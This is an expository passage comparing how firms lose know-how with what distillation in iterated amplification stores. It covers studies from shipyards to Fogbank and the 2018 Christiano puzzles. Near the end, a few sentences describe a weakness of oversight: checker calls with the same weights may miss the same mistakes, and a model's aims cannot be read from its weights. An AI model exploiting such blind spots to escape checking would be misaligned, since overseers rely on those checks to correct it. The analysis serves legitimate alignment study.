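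The lower figure comes from Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, which used monthly records from more than a dozen American yards that built Liberty ships, cargo ships of a standard design, during the Second World War. They estimated λ at about 0.75, so a yard that stopped building would have about 3 percent of its know-how left after a year. They found no clear sign that worker turnover accounted for the loss. Yards that started later were more productive at the outset, so some know-how did pass between yards, but yards already running did not seem to gain from what the others were learning.

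The shipyard estimate has not held up well. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) rebuilt the data from primary sources in the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier researchers had reported. An earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997), examined Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker had risen impressively. Much of that rise coincided with more equipment per worker and a decline in quality, as the ships became more likely to develop fractures serious enough to threaten their crews. If some of the apparent learning was due to added equipment and lower quality, a later fall in productivity need not mean that know-how was lost.

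Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found evidence of forgetting outside the shipyards, in Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner. Labor per aircraft rose again after Lockheed cut production, whereas a simple learning curve predicts that it falls with each aircraft built. Benkard estimated that the company kept about 61 percent of its experience from one year to the next. When it moved to a new version of the aircraft, only part of its experience carried over.

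The fastest loss of know-how was in pizza stores. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) used a year and a half of weekly data from 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, owned by ten franchisees of one chain. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but the store lost about half of its know-how within a month. Stores learned more from stores with the same owner than from stores with different owners.

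A depreciation rate for know-how combines several kinds of loss. A company that cuts production usually lays people off, gives those who remain less practice, and may also change the product. In Benkard's data these changes happen close together, so the 39 percent of its know-how that Lockheed lost each year can't be attributed to turnover alone. Workers who practice less would lose some of their skill even if every employee stayed.

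### Surgeons and telephone technicians

Researchers can test how far a skill moves with a person by studying surgeons who operate at more than one hospital. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, followed 203 heart surgeons who performed 38,577 operations at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that surgeons had lower patient death rates at a hospital when they had recently done more operations there. Recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

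A surgeon has the same manual skill in every hospital, so the gain must depend on something else. Huckman and Pisano suggest familiarity with particular colleagues, teams and ways of working. An anesthetist may learn what a certain surgeon will want next, much as the card players learned to expect a partner's move. When the surgeon leaves, neither can use that familiarity with a new partner. The surgeons did not choose at random where to operate, so unmeasured differences between their hospitals may explain part of the result. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that organizations perform well simply because they hire able people.

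Other know-how transfers well. In *Talking about routines in the field*, Narduzzo, Rocco and Warglien studied the first year of Omnitel, an Italian mobile phone company that had to build a national network quickly. Omnitel installed more than 600 transmitting stations in under six months and hired over a hundred technicians, none of whom knew the digital technology. One of the researchers spent six months with two of the technicians' teams.

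Omnitel had so little time to learn from experience that it relied on practices its recruits brought from former employers. Technicians who had worked with radio frequencies drew maps to diagnose faults, while others used written information. Each region's supervisor had even more influence. One supervisor set up the same system as a former employer, which wrote a standard procedure for every fault. Another saw repair as diagnosis and built shared databases and technical notes instead.

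These regional styles persisted even though headquarters wanted one company-wide system. The regions had already paid for software and training, and each practice depended on others, so changing one alone would have caused trouble. Managers also resisted deliberately, discussing their problems at meetings but keeping their solutions to themselves, because headquarters had encouraged the regions to compete. Some regions built their own record-keeping systems before the central one was ready, which made it harder to impose a common standard later.

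The supervisors could bring a general way of organizing repairs with them because it did not depend on particular colleagues, but the technicians still had a lot to learn locally. According to the supplier's handbook, they should replace the transmission board whenever a station reported a transmission error. The technicians found this advice often misleading and worked out their own routine.

### Fogbank

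Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Government Accountability Office reported in March 2009 that the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank delayed the refurbishment by about a year, and the NNSA spent $69 million solving them.

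Better records would have helped but might not have been enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* described the recovery later that year. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as closely as they could, but the quality of the material was unreliable. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which a modern cleaning step was removing. The original workers had made good Fogbank for years without knowing that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written this down or told a successor.

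Nobody had noticed this condition, which is the kind that Nelson and Winter thought every skill depends on. Nobody needed to know about it while the old plant was running with the old supplies. Without a working plant to compare with the new one, the agency also lost the means of finding out. The second shift at the car plant had a working line and the people who ran it, while the engineers making Fogbank had neither. Because production had stopped as well, the problem cannot be attributed to the departures alone.

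### Which know-how survives turnover

How much departures harm an organization depends partly on how it is run. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) analyzed four years of turnover at the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. This pattern was pronounced where managers did not follow the prescribed procedures closely, but it did not appear where they did. Good managers may both follow procedures and cope well with departures, so the procedures may not explain the whole difference. The result fits what happened at the car plant, where newcomers joined work that others had already standardized.

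General skills survive for a different reason. The organization can hire new people who already have them. Simon called turnover "a great enemy of long-term organizational memory", but thought the damage depended on what recruits already knew. The US Forest Service could count on forestry schools to send it people who had learned its values and even some of its standard procedures. By contrast, a university that wants to teach in an unusual way has to retrain every new professor.

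An organization cannot hire for know-how specific to its own workplace, and when only one person has it, colleagues may not realize what they will lose when that person leaves. Argote, McEvily and Reagans (2003), in *Managing Knowledge in Organizations*, review experiments in which groups were less likely to mention and attend to information that only one member had than information they all shared. Groups also retain more when their members know who knows what, according to the review, but this helps most while the expert is still there to ask.

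Know-how is most likely to outlast the workers when people have built it into equipment or a standard procedure, or spread it among enough colleagues, and the organization keeps using it. Familiarity between particular colleagues, skills the organization has stopped practicing, and conditions nobody has noticed are much more easily lost. Estimates of forgetting vary too widely to show how much a typical firm loses, and they seldom separate the effect of workers leaving from that of lack of practice. Even at the car plant, where most of the know-how ended up outside the workers' heads, people on the line usually had to run into a problem before anyone could fix it.

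## What the distillation step stores

Iterated amplification stores know-how in the weights that all its model calls share, so what it keeps depends on what the training examples contain. This is easy to see in the 2018 version of the algorithm, because it ran on puzzles small enough that every step can be counted.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues use *H* for the human expert who oversees the work, *X* for the model being trained, and Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*) for the two answering a question together. *X* trains on these joint answers.

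Having *H* work through every training question would take far too much of an expert's time, so a second model, *H*′, learns to play *H*'s part. The algorithm consists of four processes that run side by side:

1. The system draws a question *Q*, and *H* answers it with *X*'s help. *H* asks a subquestion *Q*<sub>1</sub>, *X* replies with *A*<sub>1</sub>, and this continues for a fixed number *k* of subquestions, after which *H* writes the final answer *A*. The system saves the whole exchange as a transcript, τ = (*Q*, *Q*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Q*<sub>*k*</sub>, *A*<sub>*k*</sub>, *A*).
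2. *H*′ trains on the transcripts. It learns to predict each thing *H* did, which means the next subquestion and, at the end, the final answer.
3. The system draws many more questions and answers them with *H*′ in *H*'s place. From each of these exchanges it saves only the question and the final answer, (*Q*, *A*).
4. *X* trains on these pairs by supervised learning. Its weights change so that, given *Q*, it becomes more likely to produce *A*.

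The transcripts record how *H* divides a question and combines the replies, and only *H*′ trains on them. *X* trains on question-answer pairs without the intermediate steps, so it has to learn to produce in one step an answer that took *H*′ and several calls to *X*. *H*′ has the easier task because it only has to take the next step, so it should need much less data from the expert.

At the start *X* answers at random, so *H* gets nonsense in reply to most subquestions. But *H* can answer some very simple questions without help, and *X* learns to copy those answers. *H* can then rely on *X* for the simple questions while answering slightly harder ones, which *X* learns in turn. The amplified system stays slightly more capable than *X*, and *X* keeps learning from it. Since *X*'s replies change as it improves, *H*′ needs new transcripts throughout. In this implementation the rounds of amplification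 and distillation run together, though they are easiest to think about one at a time.

The limit of this process is HCH, the endless tree of people consulting people. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Hubinger adds that the model could stand in for the human in a fixed share of examples, or more often when it is confident.

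### The objective

Christiano and colleagues describe *X*'s training objective in words. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that maximize

*J*(θ) = E[log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*A* | *Q*, *c*)], where *A* is the answer that Amplify<sup>*H*′</sup>(*X*<sub>avg</sub>) gives to *Q*

- *c* is the context, here the material that the question is about, such as a long design document or a map of a network.
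- *Q* is a question about *c*. The system draws both at random from a distribution *D* that the developers choose.
- *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*A* | *Q*, *c*) is the probability that *X*, with weights θ, gives the answer *A*.
- E is the average over all the questions and contexts that the system might draw.
- *X*<sub>avg</sub> is a copy of *X* whose weights are an average over roughly the last thousand training steps. It changes more slowly than *X*, which gives *X* a steadier target.

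If *X* gives the amplified system's answer a probability of 0.5, that example contributes log 0.5, or about −0.69, to the average. At a probability of 0.99, it contributes about −0.01. Training pushes the average toward zero, which *X* would reach only by always giving the amplified system's answer.

The objective rewards *X* for agreeing with the amplified system, whether or not that system is right, so *X* learns its mistakes along with its successes. *X* can also pick up judgments that nobody has stated. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. *H* might ask about each design's cost, its risks and the people it would serve. To combine the answers, *H* has to make a value judgment about how much disruption a cheaper design is worth. *X* is shown only the result, but over many examples it may learn to weigh things as *H* does. Learning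 from actual outcomes instead would mean waiting about ten years for each data point.

The distribution *D* also affects what *X* learns. It has to include both the questions people care about and the subquestions *H* will ask, because *X* must be able to answer those too. It also determines how *X* divides its limited capacity. Christiano and colleagues could easily choose a suitable *D* for their puzzles, but they say that in a realistic setting the designer would be responsible for constructing it.

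### Learning from search in games

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself, used a similar loop. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure used the network to look ahead and choose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then trained to suggest the moves that the search chose, which gave the next search a better starting point. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. This method, called expert iteration, has also worked for Hex, chess and shogi.

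The main difference is that a game has an external score. In Go, the search aims at winning, so if the network misjudges some kind of position, the program will sooner or later lose games because of it and can learn from the losses. Iterated amplification has no such check. Its standard for a good answer is implicit in how *H* divides questions and combines replies. Because it needs no score, developers could in principle apply it to something like transit planning, but they may never discover an error that *H*′ and *X* share.

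### The 63rd power of a permutation

One of the 2018 puzzles uses permutations. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. For example, a permutation of the numbers 1 to 8 might send 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 8 and 8 back to 1, while swapping 4 and 7 and leaving 5 where it is. σ<sup>*n*</sup>(*x*) is the item reached by starting at *x* and applying the rule *n* times. Here, σ<sup>3</sup>(1) = 2, because 1 goes to 3, then 6, then 2.

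*X* has to find σ<sup>*n*</sup>(*x*) for powers up to 63. *H*'s method of decomposition is to halve the power:

σ<sup>2*n*</sup>(*x*) = σ<sup>*n*</sup>(σ<sup>*n*</sup>(*x*))

σ<sup>2*n*+1</sup>(*x*) = σ(σ<sup>*n*</sup>(σ<sup>*n*</sup>(*x*)))

To find σ<sup>7</sup>(1), *H* asks *X* for σ<sup>3</sup>(1) and gets 2, then asks for σ<sup>3</sup>(2) and gets 3. One application of σ remains, so *H* looks up σ(3) without asking *X* and gets the answer, 6. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of look-up a primitive question, and *H* always receives the correct reply to it.

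For the 63rd power, *H* needs the 31st power twice and one look-up. Without a trained model, *H* would have to split each 31st power into two 15th powers, each of those into two 7th powers, and each of those into two 3rd powers. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 questions. Each question needs one look-up, and the 16 questions about 3rd powers need two more each, for a total of 31 + 32 = 63 look-ups. Following the rule 63 times would take just as many, so splitting the problem alone saves nothing. Christiano and colleagues say that none of their decompositions is efficient as a plain recursive program.

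The saving comes from *X*, because its training has already done most of the computation that the full tree would repeat each time. Once *X* can handle 31st powers, one step of decomposition answers the question with two calls to *X* and one look-up. After *X* has trained on such answers, the question takes a single call. *X* learned 31st powers from amplified answers that relied on its 15th powers, and it learned 15th powers in the same way from its 7th powers.

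*X* probably does not make 63 look-ups inside that one call. Its network has six layers for reading the permutation and three for answering, and if each layer can follow the rule about once, nine layers are far too few. The network could take a shortcut by using loops in the permutation. In the small example, 1, 3, 6, 2 and 8 form a loop of five, so 63 steps from 1 lead to the same place as three. It could also work out σ<sup>2</sup>, σ<sup>4</sup>, σ<sup>8</sup> and so on while it reads the permutation, then combine them to answer the question. The experiment does not show which method *X* uses, if it uses either.

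### Five puzzles and a hand-written overseer

The experiment had five tasks, each with its own rule for *H*. In the wildcard task, question marks stand for digits that may be 0 or 1.

| Task | Question for *X* | One step of decomposition | Queries to *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable, given 64 definitions such as *x* := *f*(*y*, *z*)? | Look up the definition, find the values of *y* and *z*, and look up *f* | 6,000 |
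| Permutation powering | Where does *x* end up after *n* steps? | Take half the steps twice, plus one more if *n* is odd | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of *f* add up to over every six-digit string that matches 0??1??? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster that contains *x*? | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, and ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
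| Shortest path | How far is it from *x* to *y* in a network? | Find the first point on the route, ask how far it is from *y*, and add one | 24,000 |

Training began with small puzzles of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever *X* reached 85 percent accuracy. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network directly on the correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than direct training did.

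It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing the amplified answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. Each answer took between three and ten calls to *X* and *H*′ to produce, and *X* trained on it about ten times.

The main benefit of iterated amplification was that it needed far less from the expert. It took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to *H*, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, because "take half the steps twice" is much simpler to learn than how to carry it out on 64 items.

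The results are encouraging, but *H* was a short program with the right decomposition already written into it. The experiment is therefore no evidence that people can break down interesting real problems, or that a model could learn the messy way they would do it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and expect realistic tasks to need many more queries. *H* also had perfect answers to its primitive questions, which an overseer studying a transit plan would not have.

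The shortest-path task shows most clearly what the weights contribute. To find the first point on the route from *x* to *y*, *H* begins by asking *X* that same question. *H* then gets a second candidate, either by asking *X* again or by picking a random neighbor of *x*. If both candidates are next to *x*, *H* asks how far each is from *y* and keeps the closer one. As a plain recursive program, this would never end. It works in training because *X*'s current guess already reflects earlier comparisons, and a random neighbor is sometimes better than that guess. *X* then trains on the better answer. If nothing carried over between calls, *H* would only ever compare random guesses.

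### What *X* keeps and what it loses

After training, developers keep *X* and discard the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues call the decomposition "an artifact of training" and expect *X* to generally use a different procedure. They consider this freedom important to the method, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

Distillation makes the work harder to check. In the tree, a reviewer could read each short exchange, but a distilled answer comes with no such record. If the developers keep *H*′, which learned how to divide questions, they can run it with *X* again and read the new transcript, though this will not explain how *X* reached the same answer alone.

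A model may still go through subtasks internally. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports tests of four language models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on fifteen two-step tasks, such as recalling a fact and then transforming it. The models carried out the two steps one after the other, at different depths of the network. But the tasks were designed to have distinct steps, and the models had not trained on the output of a decomposition tree. A distilled model might also work in stages, though not necessarily the same ones as *H*.

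*X* also stores nothing about any particular permutation or network. The system drew its contexts at random, and a training run used between 100,000 and 200,000 batches of 50 contexts each. There are about 10<sup>89</sup> permutations of 64 items, so a large permutation that had dropped out of the training data would practically never reappear. A procedure for computing powers of whatever permutation *X* received was therefore useful every time, while memorizing where one permutation sends item 17 would not have helped.

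That result comes from how Christiano and colleagues set up the training, and distillation can also store particular facts. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, trained models to behave as if they had read a prompt that was no longer there. The teacher and the student start out as the same model. The teacher sees a question together with a long prompt, perhaps with instructions and worked examples, while the student sees little more than the question. Training maximizes

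E[log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*f*(*y*) | *S*(*x*))], where the teacher writes *y* after reading *T*(*x*)

Here *x* is the question, *T*(*x*) is the question inside the teacher's long prompt, and *S*(*x*) is the question inside the student's short prompt. The teacher's full response is *y*, and *f* extracts the final answer from it. Training updates only the student's weights θ. The objective is the same kind as *J*(θ), with a well-prompted model in place of a team.

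In one experiment, Snell and colleagues gave each of four classification tasks an arbitrary number. The teacher saw a task's instructions and the student saw only its number, so the student had to store what the number meant. The researchers then shuffled the numbers and trained the student again. It scored 70 percent when given a task's new number, compared with 81 percent for the teacher, and 16 percent when given the wrong number. This shows that it had replaced the old numbering with the new one. The method worked only if the training data paired every number with text from all four tasks. Otherwise the student learned to recognize each task from the kind of text and largely ignored the number.

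The mapping from numbers to tasks is specific to one setting, like an office's code for a form. The weights stored it because the student needed it to match the teacher but did not have it in its prompt. In the permutation puzzle, *X* had the whole permutation in its input, so it did not need to store one. Developers can therefore influence what the weights store by choosing what to omit from the student's input. A bank could include its refund policy in the teacher's prompt and train the student to answer without it, though someone would have to produce enough practice questions and repeat the training whenever the policy changed.

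### Distilling reasoning into a short answer

Early experiments with language models saved a lot of computation on some tasks and failed badly on others. Snell and colleagues taught a small model to add numbers of up to eight digits. The teacher worked through each sum on a scratchpad and was right 93 percent of the time. The student trained only on the final answers. Its accuracy without a scratchpad rose from 0 to 94.7 percent, and it used an eighth as many tokens (the short chunks of text a model reads and writes) as the teacher. The same kind of training raised a larger general-purpose model's accuracy only from 1 to 17 percent, but it also raised that model's accuracy on simple word problems involving addition from 17 to 30 percent.

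*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) takes its title from psychologists' distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. One slow method it covers, Branch-Solve-Merge, uses a small decomposition tree to judge which of two responses is better. The model lists criteria, scores the responses on each one separately, and averages the scores. The researchers then trained the same model, Llama-2-70B-chat, to give the verdict directly. Its output fell from about 2,118 tokens to 4, and its agreement with human judges rose from 49.1 to 58.4 percent.

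The student probably did better than its teacher because of how the researchers chose the training examples. They had the teacher judge each pair of responses in both orders and kept only the pairs for which it picked the same winner both times. This removed many of the teacher's unreliable verdicts from the training data. The filter does not require anyone to know the right answer, and Christiano and colleagues had no step like it.

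The same approach failed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it solved 52.8 percent of them. After training to give only the final answers, it solved 7.1 percent, slightly less than the untrained model solved by answering directly. About 43 percent of the answers it trained on were wrong, but those errors alone would hardly explain the poor result.

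More likely, these problems have less in common than sums do. Every addition follows one procedure, and a computer can generate as many as the student needs. Each math problem needs a different sequence of calculations, there were only about 7,500 to learn from, and a short answer leaves the model little room to calculate. The 2018 puzzles were like the sums in this respect, so they are weak evidence that a model can absorb a tree's work on more varied questions.

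### Distilling a team of agents

More recent work often lets the student keep writing out its reasoning, and aims to replace several agents with one. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate each question for up to three rounds, then trained a single model on the results. Their students performed about 4.8 percent better on average than the same models without this training, and only slightly worse than the full debate. The student gives one response where a debate can take fifteen plus a summary, but they do not measure how much computation this saves in use. Their most elaborate method took about 20 hours of training on eight high-end processors.

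The students seem to have kept ways of reasoning more than facts. They gained most on math problems with many steps and least on medical exam questions, which depend on specialized knowledge. This makes sense because copies of one model can correct one another's reasoning but can't supply a medical fact that none of them has. Some of what the students learned also carried over to other tasks. After training only on grade-school math, an 8-billion-parameter model produced better summaries, raising its score on one test from 14.9 to 17.8.

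Training on correct answers without reasoning often lowered math scores. The 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 fell from 88.2 to 81.4 percent on GSM8K after training on answers to that benchmark's own practice problems. Similar training raised its score on the medical questions from 59.7 to 63.0 percent. A medical answer is often itself the fact to learn, but the student learns little about how to solve a math problem from its final number. Luo, Jin and colleagues suggest that the medical gains come from surface patterns in the questions, which is also possible.

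The experiment is weaker evidence for iterated amplification than it appears from the headline figure. In many of the tests, the debaters were copies of a model with 32 billion weights, and the students were much smaller. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning from a stronger model, which would help without any debate. In the case closest to iterated amplification, copies of the 8-billion-weight model debated and the same model learned from them. The best training method raised its GSM8K score from 88.2 to about 88.4 percent, a gain of three or four questions out of some 1,300, and the other two methods lowered it. The model had little room to improve on this test, but the result gives little reason to think the debate itself taught it much.

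Luo, Jin and colleagues also trained only on reasoning that led to an answer they knew was correct. In this respect their method is closer to expert iteration, because it relies on an outside check that would not exist for the tasks iterated amplification is meant to handle.

A student's size limits how much it can learn from a team. When the number of debaters rose from five to ten or twenty, the student with 8 billion weights improved modestly, while one with 0.6 billion did not benefit and sometimes got worse.

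Distillation does not always reduce the compute needed to run a model. In *Muted Distillation*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied a common method in which the student attempts a task and the teacher scores what it wrote. On tasks with many steps, the students' reasoning was longer after this training. The researchers found that the student's reasoning was distorting the teacher's scores. When they hid the reasoning from the teacher, the students' output was 57 and 53 percent shorter on two tests of office work than with the standard method. *X* took little compute to use in 2018 because its training target was a short answer, a limit that does not apply to a student that can write at any length.

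### Whether to keep the decomposition

Developers can also combine several agents into one without changing any weights, by giving a single call instructions for all the roles. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) gives three conditions under which this loses nothing: the agents' messages can be put in order, no agent has private information, and all the agents use the same model. In one example, a single call splits up a math problem, solves it and checks the solution, replacing a separate call for each step. However, the single call sees everything at once, so it gives up the separation between subquestions that made the reasoning of separate calls easier to trust.

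Researchers can also test whether the old division of labor is worth keeping, because written instructions can include it or leave it out. In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) turned multi-agent systems for data analysis into instructions for one agent. Every version kept the tools and background knowledge, but only some prescribed the original order of steps and decision rules. The agent's task was to estimate causal effects from data. Prescribing the steps raised the normalized score by 19.6 points when the score depended on choosing the right statistical method, but lowered it by 10.3 points when the score depended on how close the estimate was to the true value.

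The problems were the same in both cases. The prescribed steps led the agent to the expected method, but apparently also kept it from trying alternatives that would have scored better. Across 16 such comparisons, Xu and colleagues found that prescribing the steps helped less when differences in approach were less closely related to differences in score. This supports Christiano and colleagues' view that a model may do better if it is free to abandon the decomposition, but only for some tasks. Discarding the right procedure could be a loss where the procedure matters in itself, as it might in an audit.

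Developers may also remove local details on purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent updating a program to work with a new release of a software library. The agent replaces an outdated function everywhere, finds that this breaks something else, undoes the change, and adds a small piece of code that solves the problem locally. Before another agent learns from this record, a filtering step separates the general strategy from the details of that program. Random contexts had a similar effect in the permutation puzzle, without anyone sorting the details by hand. An agent that learned only the strategy would probably make a better first attempt on an unfamiliar program, but if it returned to the same program later, it would have to find out again which part breaks.

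## Routines and distilled weights compared

A firm's routines and a distilled model's weights both preserve a group's ability after the people or model calls that produced it are gone. Both hold know-how that is partly tacit, and people copy both by example, without writing out a full account. If the likeness is close, decades of research on firms should help predict what distillation will keep and lose.

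Weights preserve an ability more dependably than routines do once the people or model calls that contributed to it are gone. The second shift at the car plant learned among people who already knew the work, but the trained model can still answer after every call in the decomposition tree has ended. Less can also be lost when a call ends than when an employee leaves, because the employee may have knowledge that nobody else has, while the call has only the shared weights and whatever it read in its context.

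However, the copy is not quite as good as the group. In the 2018 puzzles, Christiano and colleagues found that *X* was always less accurate than the amplified system, because it was learning to imitate that system.

### Tacit knowledge and inspection

Only some of the obstacles that keep people from fully explaining a skill apply to a trained model. Speed is not an obstacle, because a developer can stop the computation at any point and read every number in it. But the developer may not know which features of the training data the model relies on, and a list of eight billion weights gives every detail without showing the overall pattern.

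A model is easier to test than a firm but harder to explain. An investigator in a factory can follow an order from desk to desk and ask each person about their part of the work. The answers will be incomplete, but each makes some sense by itself. A model has no staff who can explain their parts of the work in this way. But a developer can give a model the same question a thousand times, change one word, and compare the results. Nobody could do that with a firm, because its members would remember the earlier attempts.

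Nelson and Winter allow in a footnote that a machine may embody tacit knowledge. In the same footnote, they suggest that a close study of coordination might count machines, parts bins and even tables as members of the organization if they have a distinct role in the work. A trained model would qualify, but the same model fills nearly every position in a decomposition tree, so the organization would have very few members.

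### Copying roles or copying results

When a firm opens a second plant, it copies the first one role by role, so the division of labor carries over. Distillation copies only the answers that a group of models produced together, not how the models divided the work.

In a plant, workers don't need to know each other's jobs. After distillation, the call that answers a small subquestion has the same weights as the call at the top of the tree, so either could do the other's work. If one call fails, the developers can run another, so the system has no equivalent of a key employee.

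An error in a model's weights is present in every call to the model, while a bad habit at one workstation affects the work that passes through it. Managers can also compare that workstation with the same one in the old plant.

Developers can copy weights exactly and at almost no cost, which no firm can do with its routines. A firm risks a mutation in its routines whenever it opens a plant or replaces a key person. Developers run this risk in each round of training, because the step that puts the group's ability into the weights is inexact.

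### Surroundings, disuse and conflict

An exact copy can still fail in new surroundings, as the light-bulb machine in Hungary did. Distillation lets *X* answer without subanswers from other calls, but *X* still depends on the form of its input. The permutation puzzles named each of the 64 items with a pair of letters from *a* to *h*, and *X* probably could not have solved the same puzzles written in ordinary numerals.

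Some of these conditions may go unnoticed, as the impurity in Fogbank did. Snell and colleagues gave each task a number, but a student model could score well by recognizing the kind of text and ignoring the number, and nobody would have seen the problem until the text changed.

Disuse harms firms much more than models. A stored model gives the same responses after five years as on its first day, although the world it describes may have changed. It can also hold thousands of rarely needed skills without extra upkeep, which Nelson and Winter thought organizations do badly. It risks forgetting them only when developers train it further.

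Conflicts of interest should also cause less trouble, since no copy of the model would block an improvement to protect its position or hide a shortcut from its successor. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies are easier to coordinate than people, partly because training gives them no purpose except to solve the problem in front of them, so there are no incentives or office politics to manage. The copies can work one after another, and they needn't work efficiently, because *X* can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10 percent better than one.

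This assumes that training has given the copies no other aims, which is hard to confirm because nobody can read the aims in the weights. It also overlooks that separate interests can make checking more effective. A manager who checks on shop clerks does not share their wish to avoid work. In a decomposition tree, a call that checks another call's work has the same weights, so it may well miss the same mistakes.

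### March's model of mutual learning

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a simulation to study what an organization loses when its members agree too soon. Exploitation means using and refining existing knowledge, and exploration means trying something new. The simulation includes an organizational code, which is the set of shared beliefs and practices that an organization teaches its recruits. Members learn from the code, while the organization revises the code by learning from them.

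The simulation works as follows:

1. Reality has *m* features, each with the value 1 or −1.
2. Each of *n* members has a belief about every feature, which is 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). These beliefs start at random. The code starts with 0 on everything.
3. Where the code has an opinion and a member's belief differs from it, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> in each period. This is the speed of socialization.
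4. The code learns only from members who are right about more features than it is. If most of them disagree with the code about a feature, the code adopts their view with probability 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>. Here *k* is the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.

Suppose seven members are better informed than the code, and on one feature five hold a belief that differs from the code's and two hold the same belief. Then *k* is 3. The code's belief changes with probability 0.875 if *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.5, and with probability 0.27 if *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.1.

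March used 30 features and 50 members and ran each version 80 times. The members and the code always ended in complete agreement, but their shared beliefs were not always correct. Slow socialization eventually led to more accurate beliefs than fast socialization. Beliefs were most accurate when the code learned quickly and the members learned slowly from it.

Fast socialization helps each member at first, because the code is usually closer to the truth than the average member. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. If members adopt its views too soon, their correct minority opinions disappear before the code can adopt them. When socialization was fast, the organization did better if the code learned slowly.

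A mixture of fast learners (*p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9) and slow learners (*p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.1) beat a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, but the fast learners gained most from it, so nobody has a personal reason to learn slowly.

Moderate turnover also improved the code when socialization was fast. The newcomers had random beliefs and knew less than the people they replaced, but they were occasionally right where the code was wrong. Turnover mattered even more when March gave each feature of the world a 2 percent chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than chance. If each member had a 10 percent chance of leaving in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

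*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later simulation with more features of real organizations, also found that a little turnover offsets the harm from fast socialization. It found a large benefit from letting members experiment in moderation.

These results come from a simple model with one generous assumption. No member ever observes reality, yet the code learns only from members who are closer to the truth. People in a real organization have to work out who those members are. The assumption plays the same role as the score in a game of Go, and iterated amplification has no equivalent.

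### Fifty identical members

In a system of model calls, the weights correspond to the code in March's model, and the calls correspond to the members. Every new call starts with the latest weights, so socialization is as fast as it can be, and March's organizations learned least when socialization was fastest.

In the extreme case, all 50 members start with the same random beliefs. On average they are right about ten features, wrong about ten, and have no opinion on the other ten. The code contains no beliefs yet, so all 50 members have more correct beliefs than it does, and *k* is 50 on the twenty features where they have an opinion. Even with *p*<sub>2</sub> at only 0.1, the code adopts each of these beliefs in the first period with probability 0.995, whether the belief is right or wrong. After that, no member has more correct beliefs than the code, so learning stops, and the organization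 knows no more than one member did at the start.

This result only partly applies to a decomposition tree, because its calls do not all answer the same question. In the permutation puzzle, two identical copies answer different subquestions, and the overseer combines their replies into an answer that neither could have given. The overseer's look-ups also add facts that were not in the weights. Identical copies can therefore extend what they know, but they have much more trouble correcting an error they all share, unless a look-up or the human overseer contradicts it.

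High turnover does not help either. Each model call is replaced by a new one, but the new call starts with the same learned knowledge as the last. Any variety has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from randomness in the model's output, a different model, or people. The shortest-path puzzle needed some variety, so *H* sometimes tried a random neighbor instead of calling *X* again.

### Drift toward prior assumptions

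Later rounds of distillation raise the question of what happens when models keep learning from earlier models. To explain how languages change, cognitive scientists study a similar process called iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way.

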